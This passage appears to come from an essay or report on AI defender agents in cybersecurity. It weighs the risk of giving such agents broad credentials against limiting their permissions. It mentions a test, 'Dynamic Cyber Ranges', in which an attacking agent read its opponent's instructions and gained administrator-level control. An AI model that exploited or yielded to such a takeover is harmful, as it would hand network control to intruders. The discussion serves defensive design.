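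A defender that can contain an intruder needs powerful credentials, which make it a target. An attacker who steals read-only access to a company's logs learns a great deal, but one who takes over an agent with administrator access to every machine controls the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker that read its opponent's instructions gained this kind of access. Using separate machines solved the problem in the test, but a company would also have to protect the defender's passwords, its monitoring system and any logs that record its commands.

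Limiting what the defender can do reduces this risk but also weakens its response. An attacker who took over a system like Ghifiardi's could block users for 15 minutes at a time but could not log in to their machines. However, the system also could not change a stolen domain password or rebuild an infected server, so a person with wider permissions would still have to do those things.
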